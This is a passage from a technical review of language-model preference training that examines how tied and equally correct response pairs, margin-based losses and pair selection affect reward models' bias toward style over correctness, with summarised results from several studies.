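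For summarization, they used an existing dataset in which every pair already had a winner. They trained a model on all of it with DPO, then for each prompt treated the pair with the smallest gap between implicit scores as tied. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

Ordinary DPO cannot represent a tie, so it was trained on these pairs with one response marked as the winner. The table shows each method's best result on Chinese translation and on summarization across a range of $\beta$ values. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

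| Method and data | Translation: BLEURT | Translation: KL | Summaries: win rate | Summaries: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered the best score on both tasks. At the same $\beta$, it usually kept the policy closer to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.7$ on Chinese translation, for example, the KL divergence fell from 44.1 to 13.3.

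The tie-aware versions matched the best translation score while moving the policy less than half as far from the reference model. For summaries, their advantage was clearest when the policy stayed fairly close to that model. At a KL divergence of 10 to 13, their summaries beat human-written ones in about 68% of comparisons, compared with 64% for DPO trained on clear pairs. That gap is small for a test with 256 summaries, where each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

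The scores that the trained models gave to new translations provide stronger evidence. The team built 3,980 further pairs of each kind and measured the gaps with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Method and training data | Gap on clear pairs (mean ± SD) | Gap on tied pairs (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
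| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The model trained without ties had an average gap near zero on tied pairs, but only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled out. It predicted a near-certain winner for most pairs of translations that BLEURT rated as practically equal. A model trained this way still has strong preferences between equally good responses, because it applies the features it learned for separating good responses from bad ones at full strength.

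However, adding tied pairs did not prevent flaws in the metric from affecting the policy. BLEURT fails to penalise some long, repetitive translations. On French, DPO-RK with $\beta = 1.2$ produced translations 1.57 times as long as the references, compared with 0.98 times for ordinary DPO on clear pairs at the same $\beta$, yet their BLEURT scores were almost identical. BLEURT scores also determined which pairs were clear and which were tied, so the clear pairs could have introduced a preference for long output that the tied pairs did not remove.

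In these tests, a tie means that a metric or a trained model gave two responses similar scores. The team's NeurIPS slides describe a version closer to the pencil problem. They sampled eight solutions to each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used a random pair as a tie if all eight were correct. The team reports that including these ties improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which started at 70.9%, and attributes the improvement to the model preserving more of its correct answers. Because a verifier determines these ties, people's stylistic preferences can't affect the label.

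### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues use the Rao–Kupper model, which they call the "Bradley–Terry model with ties". Their main experiment uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 conversations with forced choices. To find ties, they used two language models to judge whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama3-70b labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2-72b labelled 3,553, or roughly 0.5% and 2% of the data. People on Chatbot Arena declare ties far more often, though they compare different responses. A developer who relies on a model to find ties may find very few.

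The full dataset had too few ties for training on it to show much effect, so the researchers built training sets with different shares of tied pairs. They used these to compare ordinary DPO with a tie-aware version. The judge was whichever language model had not labelled the ties. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties grew, and clearly beat DPO when every pair was tied.

That last result suggests that training on forced choices between responses of similar quality did harm, but not that the policy learned anything from the ties. DPO starts with a policy identical to the reference model, so every gap is 0, and a declared tie has no gradient at a gap of 0. If all the pairs are tied, tie-aware training should leave the policy unchanged, so the comparison is between an essentially untrained policy and one trained on forced choices.

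They also tried to undo the shrinkage from forced choices without collecting ties, by adding a correction to the score gap during training. A 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 55.8% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner when the judge was Llama, and in 53.7% when it was Qwen.

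### TODO and ties declared by people

*TODO* also uses the Rao–Kupper model, but with a much lower threshold. Its main setting is $\alpha=0.5$, or $\nu \approx 1.65$, which gives two equally good responses only a 24% chance of tying. The chance is 50% in DPO-RK and 67% in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, where $\nu=5$. None of these projects estimated the parameter from how often people declare ties.

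The researchers drew training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and counted a pair as tied if GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. Ties made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. Because the total was fixed, each tied pair took the place of a pair that had a winner.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scores a model's conversations out of 10, Mistral-7B did best with no ties in its training data. As the share of ties rose to 30%, its score fell from 6.74 to 6.24 with TODO and from 6.46 to 6.14 with DPO. Llama 3-8B did best with TODO and 20% ties, scoring 6.91.

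TODO beat DPO even when the data contained no ties (with Mistral, TODO scored 6.74 and DPO 6.46). The two losses then differ only in TODO's threshold, which acts as a fixed margin by which the winner's reward has to exceed the loser's. At least part of TODO's advantage therefore does not come from learning from ties. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, Mistral's average with TODO rose only from 71.0 with no ties to 71.2 with 20% ties.

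In the same work, the researchers tested ties that people declared in Chatbot Arena votes. They trained Mistral-7B on data with no ties and on data with 17% ties, then measured how often each version identified the winner in held-out comparisons.

| Method | Accuracy, no ties | Accuracy, 17% ties | MT-Bench, no ties | MT-Bench, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% | 5.50 | 5.71 |
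| TODO, $\alpha=0.1$ | 76.8% | 78.5% | 5.52 | 5.83 |
| TODO, $\alpha=0.5$ | 77.5% | 77.9% | 5.69 | 5.78 |

Human ties improved TODO's accuracy by 1.7 points with the lower threshold and by 0.3 points with the higher one. They reduced DPO's accuracy but raised its MT-Bench score. The direction of the effects fits the theory, but they are too small and inconsistent to establish much. The test also did not separate ties between two correct answers from other ties, or measure whether the model's style preferences weakened.

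### When the annotator does pick a winner

Suppose annotators compare many pairs of correct answers in which only one response has headings. They prefer the response with headings 35% of the time, prefer the plain one 15% of the time and declare a tie 50% of the time. The table shows the style weight that each treatment of ties produces in the two-feature model after training to convergence. The last column shows the model's predicted probability that the response with headings wins when there is a winner.

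| Treatment of the ties | Style weight | Headings' share of predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice, always for headings | 1.73 | 85% |
| Discard | 0.85 | 70% |
| Davidson, $\kappa=1$ | 0.81 | 69% |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu=3$ | 0.53 | 69% |
| Force a choice at random, or train towards an even split | 0.41 | 60% |

The weights are not quite on the same scale, because the models convert gaps into probabilities differently. But the preference for headings persists however ties are handled. Declared ties can weaken it, and splitting them evenly weakens it most, but the remaining labels still favour headings by more than two to one.

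Tie models help least when annotators rarely declare ties. If headings win 70% of these pairs, lose 30% and never tie, the style weight is 0.85 with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, 1.51 with Rao–Kupper and 1.69 with Davidson at the same settings. Both tie models assign a high probability to ties between equally good responses, so the fitted style weight is larger when every comparison has a winner. Fitting the tie parameter to the data would only bring the weight back to 0.85.

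All of these methods use the annotator's stated judgment, and none of them checks whether the two answers are equally correct. If an annotator prefers B to A because of its headings, the pair enters training as an ordinary win for B. Llama 3's filter keeps the pair if the preference is strong enough, and a tie model applies its usual loss for a winner. The legal dataset's rule and the GSM8K test avoid this problem because they check responses against a reference answer instead of using the annotator's preference.

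## Whether margins reduce the weight of equally correct pairs

An annotator who picks B over A for its headings may also record that B is only slightly better. Ordinary training doesn't use that rating, but a developer can use it to make the reward model learn less from slight preferences than from strong ones. This would favour correctness if annotators strongly prefer right answers to wrong ones and only slightly prefer one right answer to another. Developers usually subtract a margin inside the loss or multiply the whole loss by the strength of the preference.

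### Subtracting a margin

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used a four-point scale on which annotators rated the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. They trained their reward models with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(g-m),$$

where $g$ is the score gap and $m$ is a margin that depends on the rating. They tested a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest rating to the weakest) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0).

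With a margin $m$ and a score gap $g$, the pull of a pair is $\sigma(m-g)$. At a score gap of 0, the pull is 0.50 for a margin of 0, 0.73 for a margin of 1 and 0.95 for a margin of 3. A pair that the annotator was unsure about therefore still pulls on the scores about half as hard as a pair with the strongest preference. Larger margins can't change this much, because the pull never exceeds 1. A margin of 0 gives the ordinary loss, which trains the model to score the winner higher, not to treat the two responses as equally good.

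The margin matters more once the gaps have grown. At a gap of 4, a pair with a margin of 3 has a pull of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for a pair with no margin.

The next table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
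| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains from adding a margin are small and mostly in the strongest category. With or without a margin, the model did little better than chance on the weakest preferences. If those labels had strongly favored a style that the model could detect, its accuracy should have been higher. Most of the learnable preferences about presentation are therefore probably in the stronger categories, where the margins are larger.

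As the chat model improved, the share of comparisons in the weakest category rose sharply. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to annotators having to choose between two equally good responses. A growing share of their data therefore had a margin of 0, which reduces the loss to the ordinary one.

Margins, especially the large set, also pushed the reward scores towards two separate peaks. The researchers warn that this could affect reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. Lambert notes that Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because it helped less as scale increased, and that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

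### Multiplying the loss

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\log\sigma(g),$$

where $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times, so at equal score gaps its pull is always three times that of a "slightly better" pair.

The table compares the two approaches at the start of training, assuming every both-correct pair gets the lowest rating and every mixed pair the highest. The last column uses the earlier dataset, where the model is right 90% of the time and the response with headings wins 70% of the both-correct pairs.

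| Use of preference strength | Pull of a both-correct pair | Pull of a mixed pair | Initial growth of style weight relative to correctness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Subtract 0 or 1 (Llama 2, small) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| Subtract 0 or 3 (Llama 2, large) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Subtract 1 or 3 (HelpSteer2) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 1 or 3 (HelpSteer2) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.6 |

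Multiplying by the margin reduces the relative weight of both-correct pairs most. When the margin is subtracted instead, the effect depends on whether the lowest rating has a margin of 0 or 1, because a margin of 1 gives even slight preferences more influence than they would have in ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues give two arguments for multiplying. First, subtraction can produce a large loss on a pair the model already ranks correctly. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the loss is 2.13 with subtraction and 0.94 with multiplication. Second, annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, so giving them less weight should make training more robust. The second argument does not cover a consistent preference for headings, which annotators may also rate as strong.

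### When style earns a strong rating

How well either approach protects correctness depends on what the strong ratings mean. Suppose that half of the pairs are both-correct, that headings win 70% of them, and that the reward model recognises the correct response in 80% of the mixed pairs. After training to convergence, the two-feature model has these weights:

| Use of strength | Rating of both-correct pairs | Rating of mixed pairs | Correctness weight | Style weight | Style as a share of correctness |
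|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Any | 1.5 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Multiply | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 20% |
| Multiply | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Subtract | 0 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.51 | 12% |
| Subtract | 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 2.16 | 41% |

If annotators reserve the top rating for differences in correctness, both approaches help, and subtraction eventually helps more. Subtraction leaves the style weight almost unchanged but nearly triples the correctness weight, because the mixed pairs keep increasing it until their gaps are much larger. If annotators also give both-correct pairs the top rating, multiplication changes nothing, and subtraction makes style more important relative to correctness than ordinary training does.

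Ratings can create a reward for style even when the labels are evenly split. Suppose that headings and plain text each win half of the both-correct pairs, but annotators give wins for headings a rating of 2 and wins for plain text a rating of 1. If the model recognises every error, its style weight converges to 0 with the ordinary loss, 0.5 with subtraction and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ with multiplication.

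Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, annotators should not choose "slightly better" when the responses differ in correctness. A slight preference is therefore good evidence that the two are equally correct, or equally wrong. A strong preference is much weaker evidence that one is wrong, because both the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 guidelines allow "much better" for major differences in readability and formatting. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines' example of "better", two short answers list benefits of renewable energy, and the annotator prefers the one with more information but identifies no error in the other.

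In a separate human evaluation, Touvron and colleagues also noticed that annotators sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style when both models had answered a factual question correctly. They do not report how strong those preferences were.

### Whether margins improve recognition of correct answers

RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, has a Reasoning category that tests whether a model scores correct answers above incorrect ones in mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues used it to compare the losses on a 70-billion-parameter reward model, starting once from a general chat model and once from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

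*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons for DPO on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter model. It measures strength as the difference between the two responses' scores.

| Data and method | Ordinary loss | Subtracted | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, from a chat model | 97.9 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| HelpSteer2, after training on ratings | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
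| UltraFeedback, DPO | 75.9 | 78.1 | 76.3 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO on 5,000 pairs | 80.9 | 84.0 | 80.3 |

No approach is consistently best. In the first comparison, the ordinary loss did best on Reasoning, even though multiplication had the highest average across RewardBench (92.7, compared with 91.5 for each of the others). Chittepu and colleagues averaged their results over six training runs, so their gain from subtraction is unlikely to be chance. The HelpSteer2 figures are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose both the learning rates and which checkpoints to report.

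The losses made little difference when Wang and colleagues used them for DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, the three policies scored between 52.6% and 52.9%, with confidence intervals of nearly 3 points on either side. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) also compared several losses for training reward models and found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss gave the best overall balance.

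A developer can instead discard weak preferences, which reduces their weight to zero. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum difference in rubric scores from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The higher minimum also increased the share of pairs whose chosen response came from a teacher model, so the chosen and rejected responses may differ more consistently in style.

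### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators may use words like "better" and "much better" inconsistently. Chittepu and colleagues avoid rating scales by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. For example, an annotator could say whether B beats C by more than it beats A. The model's current score gap for the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one.

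They treat this margin as a constant when computing the gradient, so only the stronger preference changes the model. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, they limit the margin to a fixed range and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

The effect on a pair of correct responses depends on how the developer chooses which preferences to compare. With random sampling, a weak preference is rarely the stronger of the two being compared, so it seldom contributes an update. A preference stronger than 10% of the others contributes one ninth as many updates as one stronger than 90%. Chittepu and colleagues also tried iterative sampling, in which every preference is the stronger one equally often.

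| Method | Accuracy on held-out preferences | RewardBench Reasoning | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.9 | – |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 78.1 | 61.3% |
| Compared preferences, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 69.8 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1% | 76.4 | 62.4% |

Here the researchers derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback scores and used a larger reward model to determine win rates. Iterative sampling gave the best accuracy on held-out preferences but lowered the Reasoning score by about 6 points. The resulting model predicted more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones, and the researchers suspect that it overfitted to noise. Learning to favor certain kinds of presentation would produce a similar result, because it would help the model predict weak preferences without helping it find errors. The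 experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers did not separate pairs by correctness.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the strength of preferences in a sample of 5,000. Random sampling then raised the Reasoning score from 80.9 to 85.2, slightly above the 84.0 from using the score differences as margins, but the score for ordinary chat fell from 64.3 to 58.1. This is some evidence that giving weak preferences less influence can improve the recognition of correct answers, even when a model judges their strength.

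### Estimating disagreement with synthetic votes

Padmakumar and colleagues set the margin by how much people would be likely to disagree. For each training pair, they had Llama 3 70B choose a response 10 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. If $k$ of the votes favour the first response, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}.$$

A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a vote of 8 to 2 gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. The researchers subtracted this margin inside the loss and trained a small reward model on four datasets. For the test, three annotators estimated how many people out of 10 would prefer each response in 150 pairs.

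On the 106 prompts with more than one correct answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It stayed at 0.80 on the 44 prompts with a single correct answer. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.38, was on prompts with several correct answers from datasets outside the training data, but there were only 34 such prompts.

These results suggest that the method improves predictions of how divided people would be, but contested pairs remain in training. A pair of correct responses with an evenly split vote has a margin of 0 and keeps the ordinary loss, while only pairs with clearer votes gain weight.

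The 10 votes also come from one model, so they will share its biases. If that model nearly always prefers headings, the vote between A and B could be unanimous, giving a margin of 1. The margin also doesn't depend on which response won the vote. If the original annotator chose A and all 10 synthetic votes favoured B, the margin would still be 1, and training would push harder towards A.

### Selecting pairs with fewer irrelevant differences

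Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, use strength to choose the training pairs and leave the DPO loss unchanged. They distinguish desired differences, such as one answer being more truthful, from noisy ones, such as an irrelevant change of tone. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) estimates how much of the total difference is desired:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

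Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the responses' scores from an existing reward model, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

This favours mixed pairs with matching style, such as B and C in the pencil problem. Suppose the reward model scores B 0.04 above C and 0.02 above A. B and C differ by 5 tokens, and A differs from each of them by 60. Without $p$, DCRM is about 0.0017 for B and C but only 0.00008 for either of the other pairs. A developer choosing the pair with the highest value would train on B and C, which isolates the arithmetic.

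However, the choice depends on the reward model penalizing the error. DCRM treats everything that raises the reward as desired, so if the reward model rewards headings, DCRM counts them as an improvement. Two correct answers that differ slightly in layout can then have a higher value than a mixed pair with very different wording. If the layout change raised the reward by 0.01 and took 10 edits, the pair's value would be about 0.00023, nearly three times that of A and C. When every sampled answer is correct, any pair the method selects will be both-correct.

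In Huang and Goyal's experiments, the average DCRM of a training set correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, while the reward difference alone correlated at 0.43. They then sampled five responses per prompt and chose either the pair with the highest DCRM or the pair with the largest reward difference. For Llama 3.2 1B, choosing by DCRM instead of reward difference raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% with the model's own responses and from 19.4% to 21.7% with responses from Mistral 7B. Llama 2 7B gained almost nothing with its own responses, possibly because those responses were already similar.

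To see which differences remained, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent ones in each of 200 pairs. With Llama 3.2's own responses, choosing pairs by DCRM raised the share of desired differences only from 43.3% to 44.8%. Most of the prominent differences were still irrelevant to the task or favoured the rejected response.

In another training set, the chosen response always came from the stronger of two models. The stronger model's responses differed consistently in style, for instance by using more emojis, and the trained policy picked up such habits. Llama 3.2's win rate fell from 14.2% before training to 10.3% after.

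### Setting the margin by correctness

A margin based on a verifier would not depend on annotators reserving strong ratings for errors. *ReNCE* (2026) describes a rule that could work with a verifier. It compares several answers to the same prompt and gives each answer a margin equal to the best reward in the group minus its own reward, so training pushes worse answers further from the good ones. If a verifier gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0, every right answer would have a margin of 0, and a wrong answer would have a margin of 1 whenever the group contained a right one.

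*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives a margin for DPO that works in the opposite direction, shrinking as the reward difference between the responses grows. Since that difference is usually unknown, the practical version assumes it is close to zero and uses the largest margin the formula allows. If the reference policy treats the pairs alike, two equally good answers therefore get at least as large a margin as a right answer and a wrong one.

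Even with a perfect verifier, a margin of 0 would not stop a reward model from learning style from a labelled pair of correct responses. Multiplying the loss by the difference in correctness would stop this, because the pair's weight would be 0. But it would also discard useful preferences between correct answers, along with any evenly split labels that would reduce a reward for style.

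## What happens when models are trained on equally correct pairs

Margins change how much a pair counts, but not what a language model learns from it. Two projects from 2026 trained models on large numbers of equally correct pairs. Mathematics scores rose slightly in one, but in the other the model lost facts it had just learned.

### Every combination of right and wrong

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how much of DPO's benefit for mathematical reasoning depends on the chosen answer being correct. They sampled solutions from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, and used them to train the larger Nemotron-8B. They built four training sets from the same 3,500 or so problems, varying only which responses were correct.

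| Training pairs | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.1% | 56.65% |
| Right over wrong | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Right over right | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Wrong over wrong | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| Wrong over right | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |

The mathematics column averages seven tests, and the science column averages two. The base model's science figure is the average of its separate scores on those two tests.

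All four sets raised the mathematics score, including the one in which wrong answers were preferred to right ones. On science questions, training on pairs of correct answers changed the model's score by no more than 0.1 points. Training on the two sets whose rejected answers were wrong produced scores about half a point higher, which Lee and colleagues take as a hint that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

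They don't explain how they decided which of two correct solutions to mark as chosen. They also report only one result per training set and don't report how results vary between random seeds, which matters because the differences are small. If the variance in whether the model solves a given problem averages 0.1, resampling its answers would typically move its seven-test average by about half a point. The 1.1-point gap between the best and worst sets is then only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference between two averages.

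The problems were also unusual, because each one needed at least two right and two wrong solutions among the eight the researchers sampled to supply all four kinds of pair. This requirement excluded easy problems, which produce most of the both-correct pairs in ordinary data.

### What a gain can mean when the order is arbitrary

If the researchers picked the chosen solution in each pair by coin flip, the labels would favour no feature of presentation. Like any evenly split labels, they would mostly keep the model close to the reference model. The model could still memorise individual labels, but that shouldn't help it with new problems. Any gain from such data would have to come from something other than what the labels favour.

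The results with reversed labels also suggest that most of the gain doesn't depend on which solution is labeled better. If the right-over-wrong and wrong-over-right sets contain the same solutions, swapping the labels reverses the first update, so any gain from the direction of the labels in one case should become an equal loss in the other. Training on right-over-wrong pairs gained 1.9 points, and training on wrong-over-right pairs gained at least 0.8. The part of the gain that doesn't depend on direction is the average of the two, or at least 1.35 points, and the part that does is half the difference between them, or at most 0.55.

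Some of the shared gain could be an artefact. All four comparisons use the same measurement of the base model, so if the base model scored half a point low by chance, every training set would look half a point better. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from shortly before each run converged, while the base model had no checkpoints to choose from. If they judged the checkpoints on these same tests, picking the best of five equally good ones would add about 0.6 points to the measured gain.

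Training could also have a real effect that doesn't depend on the labels. *ChainPrune* (2026), a paper on shortening long reasoning, notes that DPO often raises or lowers the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses together. Training on any solutions from Nemotron-4B might therefore change how Nemotron-8B writes, regardless of which solution is labeled as preferred.

Lee and colleagues favour another explanation, that much of what the model learns is about the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This would fit the both-correct result if the chosen solutions happened to be better reasoned. It fits the wrong-over-right result less well, since the wrong solutions would have to be reasoned at least as well as the right ones.

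Their more direct evidence comes from a different dataset, which pairs a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions with those of a 3-billion-parameter model. A judge model rated each solution on five aspects of reasoning, and the researchers trained on the pairs with the largest rating differences. Training on only 1,000 pairs raised scores by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics problems and 2.3 on harder ones. Selecting pairs by step coherence, meaning how well each step follows from the one before, was the most reliable method.

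Models may well learn something useful from differences in method. But the larger model solves 93% of MATH-500 and the smaller one 61%, so many of these pairs must also differ in correctness. Repeating the selection using only pairs in which both responses are correct would show whether models learn anything from coherence alone.

### Rejecting the model's own correct answers

Yamamoto and Kawahara studied how to make a model recall facts from documents it has recently trained on. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles, mostly stories, from the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY. They then built 52,582 preference pairs from questions about the articles. The chosen response was always a reference answer written by GPT-5 mini, and the rejected one was the model's own answer.

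This recipe makes sense if the model is usually wrong, but after the first stage about two thirds of its answers were correct. The style, however, differed in nearly every pair. On multiple-choice questions, reference answers averaged 61 words and the model's answers averaged 135, and the model's answer was longer in 98% of pairs.

The researchers tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the articles. It scored 56.21% before DPO. With the original DPO learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the best checkpoint scored 52.77% and the last one 47.01%. Part of this drop came from formatting errors, since only 59–84% of the generated answers in such runs followed the required format.

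A second benchmark, AToKE, tests knowledge of facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given period. The reference answers averaged three words, and the model's own answers averaged seven. Of the rejected answers, 85.2% were factually correct, and DPO lowered accuracy from 0.885 to 0.738. Nearly all of the drop was on the newer facts, where accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.620.

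The two-feature model from earlier shows why style has such an advantage here. Let the style feature be 1 for an answer written like the reference and 0 for one written like the model's own answers. Every pair then raises the style weight, but only the share $p$ of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong raises the correctness weight. At the start of training, the style weight therefore grows $1/p$ times as fast as the correctness weight, or about 3 times as fast for QuALITY and 7 times for AToKE.

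The two-feature reward leaves out another problem that affects a policy. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including the words that state the fact. If the chosen answer states the fact in the same words, raising its probability can partly offset this decrease, but isn't guaranteed to.

Yamamoto and Kawahara repeated the AToKE experiment with two other models, each with its own rejected answers:

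| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | With their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.6% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

The harm was smallest for Gemma, whose rejected answers were mostly wrong. Length doesn't explain this, because Gemma's rejected answer was longer than the chosen one in every pair, compared with 57% of pairs for Llama. The comparison covers only three models, which also differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if the harm comes from rejecting correct answers.

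### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

Their remedy, style-debiased DPO, turns the equally correct pairs around so that they push against the style that the other pairs favour:

1. A judge model scores how well each rejected answer agrees with the facts, from 0 to 1. For QuALITY the judge also reads the source article.
2. Pairs scoring below 0.5 count as having a factual difference. Their share of the data is $p$.
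3. These pairs keep their labels and a weight of 1.
4. In all other pairs, the labels swap, so the model's own correct answer becomes the chosen one. These pairs get a weight of $p/(1-p)$.

Suppose there are 300 pairs and the rejected answer is wrong in 100 of them, so $p = 1/3$ and the weight is 1/2. The 100 pairs with a factual difference push towards the reference style with a total force of 100. The other 200 push against it with a force of 200 × 1/2 = 100. In general, $N$ pairs give

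$$Np - N(1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.$$

The swapped pairs contain no factual difference, so they don't cancel the push towards correct facts. The derivation assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair and adds to the factual difference.

It also holds only at the start of training, when every pair has the same pull. In the two-feature model, the average update to the style weight is proportional to

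$$p\,\big[1-\sigma(w_c+w_s)-\sigma(w_s)\big].$$

This is zero when both weights are zero. As the correctness weight grows, the pairs with a factual difference have less effect on the style weight, but the swapped pairs keep their effect, so the style weight turns negative. The two kinds of pairs balance again at $w_s = -w_c/2$, where writing like the model's own answers counts half as much as being right. Long training should therefore reverse the style preference.

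The length of the trained model's answers fits this prediction. Before preference training, the QuALITY model's answers averaged 28 words. With style-debiased DPO, they averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last one, where 14% of answers reached the length limit, usually by repeating a single sentence. In early trials, the swapped pairs had taught the model not to end its answers at all, so the researchers excluded the end-of-text token from the loss. They also added a penalty to the loss that applies when one of the model's own correct answers becomes less likely than it was at the start.

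Accuracy on QuALITY reached 59.17% at the best checkpoint, halfway through the training data. Over three seeds, the best checkpoints averaged 58.55%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, and all three beat the starting model. On AToKE, accuracy rose to 0.982 in a run with a single seed.

The gain on QuALITY may come partly from the model learning a more useful way of answering, which is itself a preference about presentation, and not only from removing a style preference. Ordinary DPO at the same learning rate shortened the answers to 15 words, usually with no reasoning, while the remedy taught the model to recall the story before answering. On the 443 questions that only the new model got right, the recalled passage typically contained the answer. Learning a better way of answering is a weaker explanation for AToKE, where the median answer was 10 words long.

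### Filtering and correcting for length

A simpler approach is to discard the equally correct pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara tried ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs, with two versions of the judge's score and three learning rates. The best result was 56.79%, only 0.58 percentage points above the starting model.

Filtering can't remove the style preference, because the remaining pairs also compare a reference answer with one of the model's own, so training on them rewards style as much as correctness. With the stricter judge, which left about a third of the pairs, the run at $10^{-6}$ still fell to 48.84% by the end, not much better than the 47.01% from training on all the pairs. On QuALITY, then, equally correct pairs are only part of the problem, and a consistent style difference in the other pairs can cause much of the same decline if training continues long enough.

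The researchers also tested their method without the swap and report a fall from 59.17% to 55.82%. This overstates the swap's effect, because the run without it used twice the learning rate. At that higher rate, the full method reached only 56.61%, so the swap added 0.8 points, well within the variation between seeds. At the lower rate, the full method's 59.17% was 3 points above the 56.13% from ordinary DPO on the same filtered pairs.

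Correcting for length helped somewhat more than filtering. SamPO computes each response's reward from the same number of tokens, sampling at random from the longer response, so length alone doesn't give either response a larger total. It reached 57.32% and, unlike the other methods, didn't decline late in training. But the model's answers shrank to two words, such as "Answer: B." The model still strongly preferred one way of answering, even though length no longer directly affected the reward.

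A language model made all of the factual judgements, and no human checked them. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and half of the data in the preference stage was general-purpose pairs, which probably helped preserve other abilities. The method cancels only the average difference in style, so the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe can remain if style correlates with factual quality from pair to pair. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test random labels as an alternative to the swap.

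### Varied reasoning and a fixed difference

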